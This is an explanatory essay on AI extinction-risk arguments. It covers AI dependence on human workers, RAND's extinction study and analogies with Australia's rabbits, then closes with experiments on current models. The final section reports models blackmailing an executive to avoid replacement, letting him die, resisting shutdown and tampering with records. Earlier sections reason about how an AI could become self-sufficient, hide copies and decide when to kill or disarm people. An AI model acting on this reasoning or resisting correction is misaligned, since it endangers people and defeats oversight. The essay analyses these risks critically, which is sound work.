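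Richards and colleagues are therefore still right that AI can't maintain itself. Their forecast that robotics would stay far behind other AI is less secure. They reasoned that software can be copied instantly and machines can't. Somebody does have to build each robot, but much of what robots lack is skill, and a skill that one robot learns can be copied to all the others. A superintelligence would also be a very good robotics researcher. A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth*, a LessWrong post which argues that an AI that killed humanity would be committing suicide, similarly asked whether smarter researchers wouldn't speed up robotics too.

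Another reply to the post, which is hard to answer, was that Uber needed human drivers to make money but still tried to develop driverless cars. An AI that depends on people likewise has a reason to end its dependence, and companies have the same reason to help it, since wages are one of their largest expenses. The post's author eventually agreed that AIs would stop needing people one day, but hoped that by then they would be compassionate or more interested in exploring space. The argument then depends on what an AI would value instead of what it needs.

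Richards and colleagues have a better answer. They accept that AI's dependence on humans could end, but expect the path to full automation to be long, with each major step a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene. People would certainly notice robots taking over mines and chip factories, but they might not intervene, because each step would be profitable and the AI might behave perfectly throughout.

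An AI's dependence on humans also protects fewer people than the argument suggests. An AI needs food, clothes and schools only for the people who work for it. Suppose the industries in the table employed 100 million people, and another 300 million fed, housed and looked after them. The AI would then need about 5% of humanity. The rest would have weaker protection, because harming them might disrupt the supply chains the AI relied on.

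### When an AI could manage alone

Commenters on *The AI apocalypse myth* outlined how an AI might become self-sufficient. The AI persuades people to build general-purpose robots, uses them to maintain its own equipment, and then has the robots build a factory for more robots. It never needs to take anything by force, because people would gladly sell it the machines.

An AI might not have to wait until everything on the list was automatic, because it could survive the loss of human workers if its equipment lasted until robots could take over. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of its remaining chips fail each year, nobody can make new ones, and it starts with enough robots to do 1% of the necessary work. If the robots build more of themselves and double in number every year, they can do all of the work after a little over six and a half years, when about half the chips still work. If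 they double every six months, they need only half as long, and about 70% of the chips still work.

This makes Richards and colleagues' condition too strict. But the calculation leaves out electricity, which would run short much sooner. Most power stations would stop within days or weeks without staff and fuel, and nobody would be there to repair lines brought down by storms. So an AI would need its own robot-maintained power supply before it could do without people, even if it could wait years for its first chip factory.

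It would also have to build those first robots from whatever was left. A modern chip factory buys thousands of specialised parts and chemicals from companies in many countries, and one missing item can stop production. A superintelligence might invent simpler methods or use older kinds of chip. No one knows how small an industry could be and still reproduce itself, and this uncertainty matters more than any of the figures above.

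Keeping a single copy of an AI running is much easier than maintaining the industry it would still need for large ambitions. A few servers with solar panels and batteries could run for years without help, so an AI whose only goal was to exist could be nearly self-sufficient today.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted only the death of the entire species as extinction.

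They examined three routes to human extinction. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too spread out and there are too few weapons to contaminate all the farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They still thought that several diseases together could come close to killing everyone, if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places near the poles, but very large amounts of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

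The team therefore could not rule out extinction by disease or by heating. They concluded that it would be very hard for an AI to achieve, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would fail unless it met four conditions:

- it had the objective of causing extinction
- it controlled the physical systems that would do the killing
- it could persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough
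- it could carry on without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had collapsed

The last condition connects the study to the dependence argument. An AI could cause an enormous catastrophe and then stop working because society's collapse had cut off its power, leaving the survivors to recover.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI in control of the world could take billions of years to kill everyone, and could make some people kill others, as governments have done in genocides. This is a good reason not to treat the difficulty of causing extinction as permanent. The communities that survived a disease by hiding from it would find it much harder to hide from an AI that ran the planet. But the objection assumes that the AI has already taken over, and three of RAND's four conditions are largely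 about whether it could do so.

The first condition is doubtful for a different reason. An indifferent AI could cause extinction without aiming for it if its industry heated the oceans or covered the farmland. RAND's three routes start from threats people already recognise and don't include an industry thousands of times larger than today's.

The threat argument also doesn't require an AI to kill everyone. An AI that feared a rival would want to prevent people from building one, and 800,000 scattered survivors of a plague could not run a chip industry. RAND's finding is good evidence that extinction would be difficult to cause, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that would be satisfied with killing most people or disarming them.

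### When an AI could both fear people and do without them

People can switch off power stations and withhold chips because they run the stations and make the chips. An AI that depends on human workers is therefore exposed to human interference, while one that acquires its own power supply and factories escapes much of both the dependence and the interference. This weakens the argument for killing people, since they usually pose the greatest threat to the AI when it needs them most.

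| | People could badly damage it | People could do it little damage |
|---|---|---|
| **It needs human workers** | Wants to disarm people but keep them working | Wants to keep people working |
| **It doesn't need them** | Has a reason to remove people and no practical reason to keep them | Has little to fear, so its values decide |

Today's systems would be in the top left if they had ambitions of their own. The dangerous combination is at the bottom left, where an AI no longer needs people but they can still damage it. Robots could replace a power station's staff, for example, without being able to protect the station from a missile.

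People could still damage an AI that no longer needed them. The clearest case is an AI whose factories and repairs are fully automatic but whose data centres still stand in a few well-known places. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky writes that if people realised what a large population of AIs was planning, they could attack the places where most of the servers were and destroy much of that population. He therefore expects AIs to look first for a headquarters safe from shutdown, perhaps underground or on property that human allies rented for them. An AI that found one would have much less to fear from people.

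An AI might also need some people and fear others. If one government protected it and supplied it with workers, depending on them would give it no reason to spare the population of a hostile country that was threatening to bomb its data centres. MAIM would create this situation, although the AI's protectors would normally want to deter the attack and would have their own reasons not to start a war. Similarly, an AI with the human allies Karnofsky describes could find a few thousand collaborators useful and have no use for anyone else.

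An AI with large stocks of spare parts and a growing robot workforce could reach the dangerous combination even earlier, before it was self-sufficient. Killing people would set it back by years, but it might accept that delay if it expected them to shut it down before it became self-sufficient. Its need for human workers would then be outweighed by the pressure to strike early, which can also start wars between states. If it could disarm people and keep them working, that might still serve it better.

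Finally, an AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI knows about it, and the AI could be wrong about how much it needs them. Chip-making relies on a lot of practical knowledge that engineers have never written down. An AI might discover only after killing the engineers that its robots couldn't keep a factory running, and it would then fail too, some years later.

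## Case evidence: rabbits in Australia and other introduced species

No AI has yet fought humanity for control of the world, so people on every side of the argument look for comparisons in nature. Rabbits in Australia are a popular comparison with no clear inventor, and people use it to support opposite conclusions. Some compare AI to the rabbits, which multiplied across a continent that had little to stop them. Others compare humanity to the rabbits and think a superintelligent AI would cull us as a pest. A third group also compares humanity to the rabbits but finds this comforting, because humans, though far cleverer than rabbits, have tried to get rid of them for well over a century and failed.

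### From five rabbits to a continent

An *introduced species* is one that people have carried to a place it did not reach by itself. Biologists call it invasive if it spreads and does harm. For about seventy years, Australia's rabbits were introduced but not invasive. Five domestic rabbits arrived in Sydney in 1788 with the First Fleet, which brought the first British convicts. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) cites records of over 90 rabbit importations to the mainland before 1859. At least 30% of these ended in a release into the wild. Most of the rabbits died out or stayed close to where they started.

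Thomas Austin, an English settler, wanted rabbits to hunt at Barwon Park, his estate near Geelong in Victoria. According to a relative's account, his family in Somerset could find only six young wild rabbits, so they added seven grey ones from villagers' hutches. They probably bred during the 80-day voyage, because 24 rabbits arrived on Christmas Day 1859. In 1865, Austin reported that he had killed 20,000 on the estate. To grow from 24 to 20,000 by then, the population had to double about every seven months, and the real growth must have been faster because he had not killed them all.

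*Rooting Out Invasive Species* reports that mild winters let the rabbits breed all year, and that native plants that had adapted to drought by growing slowly could not keep up with the grazing. The rabbits advanced about 100 km a year. Within 50 years they occupied an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal. Western Australia had built more than 3,000 km of rabbit-proof fence by 1907, but rabbits had crossed the line of the first fence before workers finished it.

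### Why one release succeeded

Austin's release might have succeeded because sheep farmers had, by 1859, opened up large areas of pasture and killed many of the predators that ate rabbits. If that were the whole explanation, several local populations should have started to spread, whereas rabbits all over the continent should descend from Austin's if his were different.

Alves and colleagues tested this by comparing the genes of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, Britain and France, including eight from domestic breeds. Of the 62 from the Australian mainland, 57 belonged to one closely related group, although some lived thousands of kilometres apart. The other five came from Sydney and a nearby national park, and descended from rabbits that were introduced separately and had not spread. In the main group, genetic diversity fell with distance from Barwon Park, as expected if a few animals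 founded each new population. The group's closest British relatives lived in south-west England, where Austin's family had caught their wild rabbits.

Alves and colleagues conclude that wild ancestry made the difference. Domestic rabbits are tamer and less fearful than wild ones and often have conspicuous coats, all disadvantages where there are predators. Tasmania and New Zealand fit this explanation. Rabbits had lived in both places for decades without becoming a serious pest, but their numbers exploded in the 1860s, around the time rabbits with wild ancestry arrived.

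The evidence for a single origin is very strong, but it is less certain that wild ancestry caused the invasion, because the mainland had only one great invasion to study. Alves and colleagues accept that new pasture and the loss of predators may have made the country vulnerable, and that small populations of other origins may exist in places they didn't sample.

### Viruses and resistance

Researchers suggested using myxoma virus against the rabbits as early as 1918. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that the first field releases failed because they took place in dry country without the mosquitoes that carry the virus. In December 1950 the virus began to spread from trial sites in the wetter Murray Valley, and it reached much of south-eastern Australia in one summer.

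The virus cut rabbit numbers by more than 90%, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. But two years later, the virologist Frank Fenner showed that milder strains had appeared and that rabbits were evolving resistance. Milder strains can outcompete the deadliest ones because a rabbit that takes longer to die gives mosquitoes more time to pass the virus on. Resistance spreads because resistant rabbits are more likely to survive and breed.

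A second virus, a calicivirus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, escaped in October 1995 from Wardang Island, off South Australia, where researchers were testing it. It spread across the whole country within a year. *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data* reports that rabbit numbers initially fell by more than 90%, but later monitoring found average reductions of 67% in drier areas and only 28% in wetter ones. *Emerging Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Virus 2 (RHDVb), Australia* (Hall, Mahar and colleagues, 2015) reports that a new variant, which no one had planned to use, was found in a wild rabbit in May 2015, five years after its first known outbreaks in France.

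Rabbit numbers in Australia are rising again. *Feral rabbit numbers are booming, so do myxomatosis and calicivirus still work* (Smith, 2026) gives an estimate of 200 million and reports that the country ideally needs a new biological control every 10 to 15 years. AAP's *Researchers race to contain rabbits as numbers explode* reports that rabbits do about A$200 million of damage to farming each year and threaten more than 300 native species and ecological communities. An expert quoted there thinks the damage would be five times as great without the viruses used to control them.

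That works out at about one dollar of farm damage per rabbit per year. The Australian Government's *Joint media release* announces a partnership worth A$4 million, or 2% of one year's farm damage, to begin looking for new strains of calicivirus. In the release, Tanja Strive of CSIRO, the national science agency, says the aim is to keep rabbits "suppressed below damaging levels", and nobody proposes killing them all.

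### AI as the rabbit

Oliver Sourbut, who writes mainly about AI and computer science, compares AI with Australia's introduced species in the essay *Invading Australia*. He argues that anything able to copy itself is extremely hard to recall once people release it.

Sourbut's main example is the cane toad. In the early 20th century, beetles were ruining Australian sugar cane, and a South American toad would eat them. Farmers' advisers overruled a few objections and brought in about a hundred toads to breed and release. But cane toads are poor jumpers and climbers, and the beetles live near the top of the cane. The toads ate almost everything else they could find, multiplied, and poisoned the predators that tried to eat them. Sourbut treats this as a failed safety test, because the toads behaved as people hoped in the laboratory but not in the field. He wants people to think very hard before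 letting AI copy itself even partly on its own, because it would take only one accident.

The rabbits support that warning in two ways. First, if each release had a 1% chance of starting an invasion, a hundred releases would have a 63% chance of starting at least one. Second, seventy years of harmless rabbits were poor evidence that the next shipment would be safe, because the rabbits in it were different. A developer's long record of harmless AI systems would likewise be poor evidence that the next system was safe if it had an important new ability.

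But famous invasions are a biased sample. Biologists have a rough guide called the tens rule: about one imported species in ten gets into the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, which makes one pest per thousand imported species. Later counts found much higher rates for mammals and other vertebrates, with around half of introduced species establishing themselves. Repeated releases also matter. According to *The genetic signature left by the range expansion of red foxes*, people released foxes near Geelong at least five times between 1845 and 1873 before foxes took hold. Australia now has more than 7.2 million of them. Nobody has comparable figures for AI systems that escape, so we can't use the history of invasions to estimate how likely a first serious escape is.

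AI also differs from rabbits in how it would spread. Rabbits found food almost everywhere they went. A copy of an AI needs chips and electricity, and their owners may notice that something is using them. But a new copy would have all of the original's knowledge from the start, while a newborn rabbit takes months to mature. Rabbits also could not anticipate the virus used against them, whereas a capable AI might predict an attempt to remove it and hide copies in advance.

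Planning could make an AI less invasive too. Rabbits multiply because evolution favoured the ones that bred most. An AI with a limited goal might stop at ten copies of itself because it had no use for more. This restraint would be less reliable if many slightly different AIs were copying themselves without supervision. The ones that copied themselves most would become the most common, whatever their makers had intended, and the comparison with rabbits would be much closer.

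Sourbut doubts that people can usually control one self-copying thing by releasing another. His one exception is a moth that brought Australia's prickly pear cactus under control while doing little harm to other plants. The rabbit viruses are a partial exception, since they have kept rabbit numbers down for decades without killing native animals. Both worked because they attacked a narrow range of species. An AI built to hunt down other AIs would need to be similarly selective, and the biological cases are no assurance that anyone could build one that is.

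This version of the comparison supports only one of the reasons an AI might end human life. Rabbits harmed native animals as a side effect, by eating their food and taking their shelter. Scimex's *Primary producers and threatened species get big lift from rabbit biocontrol* reports that small desert mammals, such as hopping mice, became 365% more abundant after the first calicivirus arrived. A self-copying AI could likewise do enormous damage without judging whether people are dangerous or unnecessary, and without being a superintelligence.

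### Humanity as the pest

In the film *The Matrix*, a program named Agent Smith tells a captured man that humans multiply until they have consumed every natural resource and then move on, like a virus. *Was Agent Smith Right?* argues that this describes an invasive species better than a virus, and uses Australia's rabbits as an example. Most living things would spread this way if they had plenty of food and no predators. Humans are unusual because they remove the limits themselves, by killing predators and turning wild land into farms. The essay asks people to recognise this and act with more care. It doesn't recommend a cull, but it is easy to imagine a superintelligence that managed the planet treating people as Australians treat rabbits.

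Whether an animal is a pest depends on what the people managing it want. Australians want fewer rabbits because they want sheep, crops and native wildlife. In Spain, the same species feeds more than 40 kinds of predator and makes up over three-quarters of the diet of the Iberian lynx, according to *What Are the Keys to the Adaptive Success of European Wild Rabbit*. Myxomatosis and calicivirus have wiped out some local populations there, and the country has run national programmes to increase rabbit numbers.

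An AI would therefore regard people as pests only if they damaged something it wanted. An AI that valued wilderness above everything might see them that way. One that cared only about digits of pi would not mind what happened to forests, though it might still want the energy people use or fear their interference. The pest comparison adds no motive beyond these. It can also mislead, because it depends on the assumption that a superintelligence would share the environmental values of the person making it.

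A policy can kill most members of a species while leaving the species secure. The modest aims of Australian rabbit control suggest that a sensible manager stops well short of extermination, but a 90% reduction in the human population would still mean more than seven billion deaths.

People, unlike rabbits, can bargain, so an AI might need far less effort to get them to stop obstructing it than to cull them. But people can also build weapons or a rival AI, so they would be a greater threat to it than rabbits are to Australians.

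### Humanity as the survivor

The best-known hopeful argument uses another Australian animal, the emu. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, includes an "Argument From Emus". In the 1930s, Australians sent soldiers with machine guns to help struggling farmers by killing emus. The birds scattered and avoided open battle, and the soldiers gave up. Cegłowski tells the story as a joke, but his serious point is that a group with superior intelligence and technology can still lose to animals.

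MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, then with traps, poison and birth control. They could probably engineer a disease to kill every rat if they weren't worried about its side effects. MIRI adds that mosquitoes genetically modified to have only male offspring might drive a mosquito species to extinction.

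The Emu War is weak evidence for Cegłowski's point, because Australia hardly tried. The 1932 expedition to Western Australia sent an officer and two soldiers with two machine guns against about 20,000 emus. By the officer's count, they killed 986 birds with 9,860 rounds. When the government paid bounties instead, hunters claimed more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. Emus are still numerous today mainly because nobody needs to eliminate them.

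Rabbits are a better case for Cegłowski, since Australians have fought them for much longer and with real scientific effort. They also count against a simple reading of MIRI's reply. The methods improved, from fences to viruses, but the rabbits adapted too, and no later virus has clearly worked better than the one from 1950. Rabbit-Free Australia (2024) describes a series of recoveries, each cut short by a new biological control. The genetic methods MIRI mentions could change this, but AuctionsPlus quotes the head of Australia's Invasive Species Council as saying they are at least two decades from having an effect on rabbits.

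Still, the rabbits survived control efforts that were limited by cost. PestSmart's *Economic and environmental impacts of rabbits in Australia* treats rabbit control as an investment. Ripping up a warren costs about $10–20, which is more worthwhile beside a field of canola than beside cheaper crops. Farmers can eliminate rabbits from a small area, according to Australian Wool Innovation, but doing so across the continent would be much harder.

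Eradicating rabbits from Macquarie Island, which lies between Tasmania and Antarctica, cost about A$25 million. The island covers 128 square kilometres and had more than 100,000 rabbits. In 2011 Australian authorities released calicivirus there and dropped poison bait from helicopters, and hunters with dogs then searched for survivors. The authorities declared the island free of rabbits, rats and mice in 2014. The project cost nearly A$200,000 per square kilometre. At that rate, clearing the roughly five million square kilometres where rabbits live on the mainland would cost A$1 trillion, or 5,000 times the damage they now do to farms each year. The mainland differs from the island in many ways, but Australians clearly have a good financial reason not to attempt eradication there.

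Managers also limit the harm they are willing to do to other animals. The bait on Macquarie Island killed more than 2,000 birds, a loss they accepted on one small island but would not accept everywhere. Viruses are a bigger problem because they spread. *Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus* warns against genetically strengthening the newest calicivirus, since it could reach native rabbits and hares on other continents. If it killed enough rabbits in Spain, the lynxes that feed on them could starve.

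A superintelligence might face neither limit. If it had its own industry, A$1 trillion worth of effort could be a tiny share of its resources. An AI indifferent to other species would hold back only where the side effects damaged something it could use. The survival of rabbits is therefore good evidence that a cleverer opponent with limited motives may leave a species alive, but weak evidence about an opponent willing to do whatever extermination takes.

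Rabbit populations also recover much faster than human ones. At the rate seen at Barwon Park, a rabbit population cut by 90% would return to its old size in about two years. The human population has never grown much faster than 2% a year, and at that pace the same recovery would take more than a century. Resistance that spreads through rabbits in a few years would take many generations to spread through people. Unlike rabbits, people would have to rely on vaccines, quarantine and shelters, and therefore on outthinking whatever was attacking them.

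On a remote island, people can eradicate a species once its numbers are low. People brought cats to Marion Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, in 1949, and by 1975 there were more than 2,000. According to *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control*, a cat virus released in 1977 cut the population to about 600 within five years. Hunters and trappers removed the rest, and the island has had no cats since 1991. The virus alone would have left survivors, as the viruses used on rabbits do. Hunting and trapping worked because the cats couldn't leave the island and people kept looking for them.

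### Extinction without intelligence

Richards and colleagues reject the argument, drawn from the history of life, that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out less intelligent ones. The only cases they know of in which a species destroyed a less intelligent one involve humans, while less intelligent species have often destroyed more intelligent ones. Their main example comes from the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, when plants spread rapidly over land and changed the atmosphere. Many scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

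They write that one species causes another's extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the climate or its habitat. They argue that current AI does none of these, because it depends on people for its resources, can't physically hunt them, and affects the climate only as much as people allow. They also object to picturing nature as a ladder with the cleverest species at the top, because species depend on one another and natural selection often favours cooperation.

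Richards and colleagues are right that intelligence doesn't usually decide extinctions. *Was Agent Smith Right?* reports that introduced species have contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%, and that most of these species were animals such as rats and snakes. But an AI that no longer depended on people could ruin their habitat as thoughtlessly as plants changed the Devonian atmosphere.

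Critics answer that the last 100,000 years differ from the rest of the history of life. Rhinos are far stronger than people, but people could make guns, vehicles and international markets, and they have hunted rhinos almost to extinction, partly because some believed the horn was a medicine. Grizzly bears once lived where Los Angeles now stands, and California has none left. These examples show that intelligence can give one species overwhelming power over another, but they don't show that the more intelligent species always wins.

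North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early 19th century, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. People hunted the birds for meat and cut down their forests, but had no plan to exterminate them. Australia's rabbits, by contrast, survived a deliberate campaign. A species' chances of survival seem to depend less on whether people want it dead than on how fast it breeds, whether killing it is profitable, and whether it can live in the places people create.

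### Species that live side by side

A more optimistic argument starts from how rarely one species exterminates another. Its supporters sort the alternatives into three kinds:

- **mutual benefit:** people protect bees because bees pollinate crops, and Ethiopian wolves leave young gelada monkeys alone, apparently because both species gain from staying close together
- **avoidance:** people and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a swimmer finds it easier to move away than to kill every jellyfish
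- **indifference:** people and most plankton have nothing to do with each other

They argue that AI should follow the same pattern. A more capable AI could kill people more easily, but it could also avoid them or cooperate with them more easily, so greater power alone is no reason to expect a larger share of disasters.

This corrects the idea that power always leads to extermination, but the count depends heavily on which species are included. Most species have little to do with people because they live in the deep sea, in soil or in places that people don't want. Animals that needed the same land as people are more relevant, and they have done much worse. Wild animals now make up only about 4% of the world's mammals by weight, and nearly all the rest are people and their livestock. People would be in the same position as those wild animals if an AI wanted most of the Earth's surface.

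The claim about power has a similar weakness. When it becomes easier both to kill the weaker side and to avoid it, the choice depends on which is easier and on how much the stronger side now wants. People with stone axes left most of the rainforest standing because they couldn't clear it. Once they had bulldozers, they could have gone round it, but they often cleared it to use the land.

"Coexistence" can also include a lot of killing. Supporters of the argument count mosquitoes as a success because the species survive, even though people kill huge numbers of them. They also suggest that domestication might suit humans, as it seems to suit pet cats, but domesticated humans would still be permanently disempowered. The argument is therefore much stronger as a case that extinction is unlikely than as a case that people would keep their freedom.

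### What comparisons with animals can establish

Several factors that decided the outcome for rabbits in Australia are absent in the case of superintelligent AI and humanity, which weakens the analogy.

| | Rabbits in Australia | An AI that spreads among people | People facing a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth** | Doubled about every seven months | Can copy itself quickly if it finds chips and power | Need a century or more to grow tenfold |
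| **Response to attack** | Evolved resistance within years | Could hide or redesign itself | Evolve slowly, but can invent defences |
| **Bargaining** | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| **What holds the opponent back** | Expense and harm to other species | People's need for the same computers | Whatever the AI values or still needs |

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. Rabbits survive on mainland Australia, so the more intelligent side doesn't always get rid of the other, but their eradication from Macquarie Island shows that it sometimes can. The years before 1859 show that a long run of harmless introductions doesn't guarantee that the next will be harmless. Cases can also suggest what to look for in AI, such as the ability to copy itself without help, or testing under conditions that differ from real use.

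Animal cases cannot give a probability that a superintelligence would kill people, because people can choose examples that fit what they already expect, such as the passenger pigeon to predict disaster or the bee to argue against it. A fair estimate would need a large set of similar cases, picked before anyone knew how they turned out. No such set exists, because no species has ever faced a newcomer that it had built itself and that could out-plan it in every way.

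That last difference could help people or harm them. Native animals had no say in which rabbits arrived, whereas people can decide what kind of AI to build and whether to release it. But Austin also had a choice, and he asked for wild rabbits because he wanted to hunt them. Their wildness probably made them invasive. AI companies want systems that can work for long periods without help and get round obstacles, and those abilities would also make an AI harder to stop if it had the wrong goals.

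## Experiments: how current models act when people stand in their way

Since 2025, researchers have put language models into staged situations where a person is about to switch the model off, replace it or overrule it. Some models blackmailed the person or bypassed the shutdown. The three main explanations for this behaviour make different predictions.

The model may be reasoning instrumentally, acting against the person because their plan would stop it from reaching its goal. Its behaviour should then depend on what it stands to gain, not on its name or role. Or it may be imitating the many stories in which an AI fights to survive, in which case its name, its role and the stories in its training should matter a great deal. Or the test itself may produce the behaviour, through unclear instructions or a scenario that leaves few other options, and clearer instructions should then make it disappear.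 More than one of these explanations can be true, even of the same experiment.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025), each model handled email for a made-up company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. The model could accept the shutdown, argue against it, or threaten to expose the affair. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version, a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and some models did.

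Anthropic tested 16 models. It concluded, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that models from every developer did harmful things in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave them few other options, so the rates can't be used to predict how often models would do this in ordinary office work.

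The comparison conditions gave the most informative results. No model used blackmail when the company's plans agreed with the model's goal and nobody intended to replace it. When the researchers gave the model no particular goal but kept the threat of replacement, most models still used blackmail, even though, according to the emails, the new system would have exactly the same priorities and do the job better.

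The instrumental explanation doesn't fit that last result well, because an agent that cares only about its goal should welcome a better replacement with the same goal. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the new system, which would be a sensible instrumental reason to resist. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical, or made up a rule that allowed it. Those answers read more like lines from a familiar kind of story than like reasoning about how to achieve a goal.

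The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model resorted to blackmail because it recognized the scenario as fictional and was playing along. The result is weaker evidence about how the model would act in a real company, because the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random. Whatever led the model to conclude that it was in a test may also have made it less likely to choose blackmail.

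### How Anthropic trained the blackmail away

Newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a perfect score for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system cards, or reports, that Anthropic published with later Claude models also describe substantial progress.

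Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think that Claude 4 had learned good behaviour almost entirely from ordinary chats without tools, and that in an unfamiliar job it fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction, and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

Several results support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. The name didn't change the model's prospects, so instrumental reasoning doesn't explain the difference. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. *Simple Role Assignment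 is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar drop in GPT-4.1, from 65% to 11%, when the model was given the role of a "principal" without further training. That study's starting rate was 15 points below the one in Fortune for the same model, so the details of the set-up matter too.

Imitation is therefore the best explanation for much of the blackmail. The Next Web (2026) points out that harm done by an AI playing a villain is as bad as any other harm. The cause does affect the remedy, however. New stories and examples can change a habit that a model learned from stories, whereas almost any goal would still give the model instrumental reasons to resist.

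How much the perfect scores mean also depends on how Anthropic fixed the problem. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, with responses in which the AI behaved well. Its average rate of misconduct over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained why the bad option was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well.

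The advice also improved behaviour in other tests, but training on copies of the tests helped much less elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. A developer could therefore get a model to score zero without making it much safer. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

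### Models that wouldn't stop for a shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether thirteen models would resist shutdown during an ordinary task, working through a list of maths problems. Thorstad (2026) describes the test in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Partway through, each model received a notice that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

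Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. The difference may come from where the instruction appeared in the prompt, since Palisade tried putting it in different places.

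A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. The team built its own version of the test and ran each condition 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the team told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown matters more than the task, and how to comply | 100% |
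| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% is not comparable with Palisade's figures, because the DeepMind team counted any delay as a failure, even if the model was only saving its work. The important result is in the fourth row, where the model never resisted after learning that its operators would wipe and replace it. A model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted most in that case. With the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

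One of Palisade's researchers has since agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete the task, not from a general wish to survive. People disagree about whether that is reassuring. Some think an AI, like Omohundro's chess robot, could resist shutdown without a lasting desire to survive, because it can work out during each task that being switched off would stop it from finishing.

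Others reply that a model that gets its goals from instructions is much easier to control, because people can tell it to put a rule before the task, as the DeepMind team did. They worry more about an AI with a lasting goal of its own that no instruction would override. Their opponents answer that nobody can list in advance every harmful shortcut an AI might find.

The experiments support the second group for the models that Palisade and DeepMind tested, because those models complied once the order was clear. They don't show that a model trained to pursue much longer projects would do the same. Putting obedience above everything can also be dangerous. In one of Lynch and colleagues' 2026 scenarios, a company founder asked his AI assistant to help him mislead investors, and DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs.

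Thorstad argues that Palisade's test provides little support for claims about catastrophe, because nothing in it caused serious harm, it was a single study of a single task, and most of the resistance to shutdown that remained after clear instructions came from Grok 4. The first reason is the strongest, since a model that ignores a shutdown notice to finish some maths might still stop if its work were about to kill people. The test is therefore evidence about the first step of the threat argument, that an AI with a task has a reason to avoid interruption, but not about how much harm an AI would do to avoid it. The published rates are for 2025's models, so they don't show whether the behaviour has since become rarer.

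### When a model suspects a test

Lynch and colleagues looked for new kinds of misconduct in 2026 models. In one scenario, an AI agent works on a research project that will remove another model's internal patterns for introspection. The agent has objected that the change would leave that model unable to withdraw its consent. The project leader has overruled the agent and restricted where it can post.

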